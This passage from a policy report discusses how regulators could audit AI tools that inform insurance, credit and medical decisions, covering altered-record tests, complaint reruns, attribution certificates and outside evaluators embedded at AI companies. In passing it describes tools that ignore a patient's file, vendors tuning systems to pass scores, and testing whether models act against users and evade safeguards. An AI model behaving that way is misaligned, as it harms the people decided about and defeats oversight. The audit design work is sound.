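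Repeating questions also adds less evidence than asking new ones. If an assistant always treats a given question the same way, running 100 questions three times each provides only as much evidence as 100 tests. Finding no failures would then put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 different questions would give.

The sample must also match real use. Suppose a tenth of a bank's applicants are self-employed, and its assistant answers without using the file in 10% of their cases but never in anyone else's. The overall failure rate is 1%, but a test on 300 salaried applicants would find no failures, however many times the bank repeated it.

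A random sample of 300 would include about 30 self-employed applicants. If all 30 tests passed, the bank could say only that the failure rate for that group was probably below 9.5%. To say it was probably below 1%, the bank would need 300 passing tests on self-employed applicants alone. The same applies to unusual patients under California's rule on insurers' tools.

Even a representative sample gives no bound for kinds of answer that the edits can't test.

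### Reruns after a complaint

When a patient or borrower complains, the regulator could require the organisation to rerun that case with altered evidence. For example, if a bank refused a loan because of a short credit history, it would lengthen the history throughout the file and run the assistant again. If the result stays the same, the bank should have to explain why.

The runs cost little, so the organisation can repeat them many times. After ten matching results, the upper bound on the failure rate for that edit is still 26%, and after 100 it falls to 3%. The bound covers only variation between runs of the same edit, not other changes to the file.

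An organisation could pass the audit by choosing an edit to the documents that would change any system's answer, such as raising the rehabilitation recommended in a note from 14 days to 200. The regulator or the person complaining should therefore choose the edit.

If the AI provider has withdrawn the model, a sensible fallback would be a fresh decision by someone who has read the file but hasn't seen the tool's recommendation. The complainant may have wanted this from the start.

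### Designs that limit what the model can do

Where the law requires a decision to be based on the file, a regulator could go further and require either a tool that answers only with extracts from the file or a rule-based program. The rule-based program gives the strongest evidence, because an auditor can test exactly how each recorded fact affects the decision.

One feature of Moghaddam's proposed design suits California's rule. For each kind of decision, the organisation lists the steps the argument must contain, and a fixed program rejects any argument that is missing a step. An insurer could require separate entries for the patient's history, the circumstances the doctor described and the other relevant clinical information. The program also accepts evidence only from approved kinds of source, so statistics about similar patients could not replace the patient's record.

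A language model could still fill each entry with a true sentence from the record and recommend the usual 14 days anyway. The insurer would need to use altered records to test any step that a model performs.

Rule-based designs are the most expensive option because people have to write and maintain the rules. They are reasonable for income thresholds, eligibility conditions and dose tables, but a poor fit for judgements such as medical necessity.

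### Why regulators should not accept a certificate for each answer

Regulators should not currently require or accept certificates, based on attribution scores, that an answer relied on its documents. A vendor might offer to attach one to each answer, which may look better than the measures above.

The results from Abbas and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how useful a certificate that a claim relied on the supplied documents would be. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without any passages, 191 followed the altered passages and 29 came from memory. The best detector distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.651. If a vendor set the threshold to refuse a certificate to 90% of the recalled claims, and the scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, certificates would go to about 44 of the 191 claims that followed the passages and 3 of the 29 that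 did not.

About 6% of the certified claims would have come from memory, compared with 13% of all claims. But more than three-quarters of the claims that followed the passages would have no certificate. The scores also depend on the model, so the vendor would have to recalibrate them after each update. And if certificates had legal value, vendors would have a reason to tune their systems to the score.

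A certificate based on membership inference would be even less useful, because a clean result barely changes the probability that the model trained on a given document.

Attribution scores can still help an auditor decide which answers to rerun. An auditor can sometimes prove where a single value came from, as in the bank-balance example, but that proof doesn't depend on either kind of score.

### Who should run the tests

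The organisation that runs a system can test it most cheaply and knows most about it, but it also has an interest in the system passing. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Humane Intelligence, argued that when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", the results can be biased and may not apply beyond one setting.

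Developers accept outside testing, with conditions. A report by the Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise in appropriate contexts. Government testing bodies support outside testing more strongly. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". Both documents are about advanced AI in general, but a developer testing its own hospital assistant has the same conflict of interest.

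An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the insurer it audits chooses it, pays its fee and can replace it the next year. To make auditors more independent, a regulator could assign them or collect the fees itself. International rules for certifying AI systems are also unfinished. *International Standards on AI*, a list kept by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), includes ISO/IEC 42007, a draft framework for designing certification schemes that was open for comment until 3 November 2026.

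Regulators could also write their own tests and keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* describes a precedent, with independent evaluations on data that developers have not seen. A secret test lets regulators compare vendors and is harder to train for. But it can't cover every hospital's own documents, and a vendor may be able to read the questions in its logs once the regulator has used them.

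UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold some sensitive details, partly to keep test data from contaminating later results. French government evaluators advise teams with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform. On that principle, a regulator with a small team should test tools that prepare refusals of care or credit before tools that look up references.

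The best arrangement is probably for organisations to run the routine tests and independent auditors to repeat a sample of them. The regulator would hold some secret test questions and have the power to test without notice.

Unannounced tests matter because a system that passed in March may have a new model or new instructions by June. An inspector could use an ordinary doctor's account to ask about an invented patient. To safely alter a guideline supplied to the system, she would need a separate copy of the system, taken at a time she chose. She could then check that the copy's model version, instructions and documents match those in the live system's log.

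### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently shown that outsiders can examine confidential systems on site. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

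In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. One of the four published its terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The main restrictions are:

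- OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions.

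An evaluator's right to describe restrictions on its work has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

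These evaluators test AI models for dangerous behaviour, not for whether a hospital assistant relied on a guideline, and the companies let them in voluntarily. A regulator with inspection powers could set the terms of access and require the unredacted report. It should also adopt the rule that lets evaluators disclose publicly what they could not examine, because otherwise readers may mistake a limited test for a complete one.

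### Patient privacy and trade secrets

Tests on real records expose private information, and invented records may be too tidy to reveal important faults. An auditor could start with invented patients and then test a smaller number of real files on the hospital's own computers, without taking copies away. The California Department of Insurance reminds insurers not to use patient data beyond its intended purpose, so a regulator that wants tests on real records should state that such audits are a permitted use. The draft international standard described by VDE would give outsiders access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

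Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. An auditor can test a system with altered documents by looking only at its answers, without seeing its source code. In a case about whether the system relied on the records it was given, a judge could order the company to run a set of altered records under an independent expert's supervision and disclose only the results. If the company objected to that, the court could reasonably settle the objection using the procedure for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

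### Testing outcomes or proving individual consideration

An alternative to all these duties is to judge systems by their results and hold professionals liable for mistakes. On this view, a patient needs the right treatment, and an insurer with a low error rate should not have to explain how its software read each file. Rules about process also cost money and may keep useful tools out of small clinics. UnitedHealth's defence, that physicians make its denials, partly resembles this view.

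Outcome tests are worth having because they catch errors that a reliance test would miss, such as a wrong guideline. But average results hide what happens to unusual people. If 90% of patients with a certain fracture need 14 days of rehabilitation, a tool that ignores every file and always approves 14 will be right 90% of the time. It will fail every test that changes the recommended number of days in the record, because its answer will stay the same.

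Liability also has a gap, because a patient can sue only if she suspects that something went wrong, and she needs evidence to win. Few of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, according to the complaint. Without records and reruns, professional liability would depend heavily on the few people who challenge decisions.

The opposite demand is for proof that the decision-maker considered each person individually. This concern underlies both the UnitedHealth lawsuit and California's statute. Supporters can fairly say that a low average error rate does not resolve the complaint of someone whose file nobody read. Being heard has value even when it doesn't change the result, and a person whose evidence a system ignored has no way to correct that.

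Regulators could reasonably demand a log showing that the person's file reached the tool, tests showing that the tool responds to unusual files, and a rerun or a fresh human decision for anyone who complains. For refusals of care, the insurer should also record what the physician opened before signing. These demands would be better than requiring proof for every answer, which companies would probably meet with something that looked like proof, such as a citation, a score or a signature. They would not fully prove that each file was considered individually, but they would make it much harder for an insurer to ignore one unnoticed.

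### Evidence for each legal demand

The table lists the main kinds of legal demand, the evidence that could meet each one, and the evidence that organisations may be tempted to offer instead.

| Legal demand | Evidence that could meet it | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the statement (Rule 11) | The lawyer's own reading of each source, and a check that it is still good law | A vendor's published error rate |
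| A clinician can review the basis (FDA's fourth criterion) | The relevant passage and its edition, shown with the patient details used and any gaps in them | A link to the guideline |
| The determination rests on the patient's record (California and Maryland) | A log showing that the record reached the tool, altered-record tests that include unusual patients, and a rerun after a complaint | A citation to the record, or an attribution score |
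| The stated reasons are the factors actually considered (Regulation B) | The conditions that a rule-based program applied, or reruns in which changing the stated factor changes the decision | A letter whose reasons match the file |
| The explanation describes the procedure actually applied (GDPR) | Records of the inputs, model version and steps, and an account of how different data would have changed the result | A general description of the system |
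| The system keeps traceable logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Logs from which an inspector can rebuild past answers | A list of errors and timestamps |
| A professional reviews each denial (Arizona) | Records of what the reviewer opened, and results from occasional planted errors | A signature |
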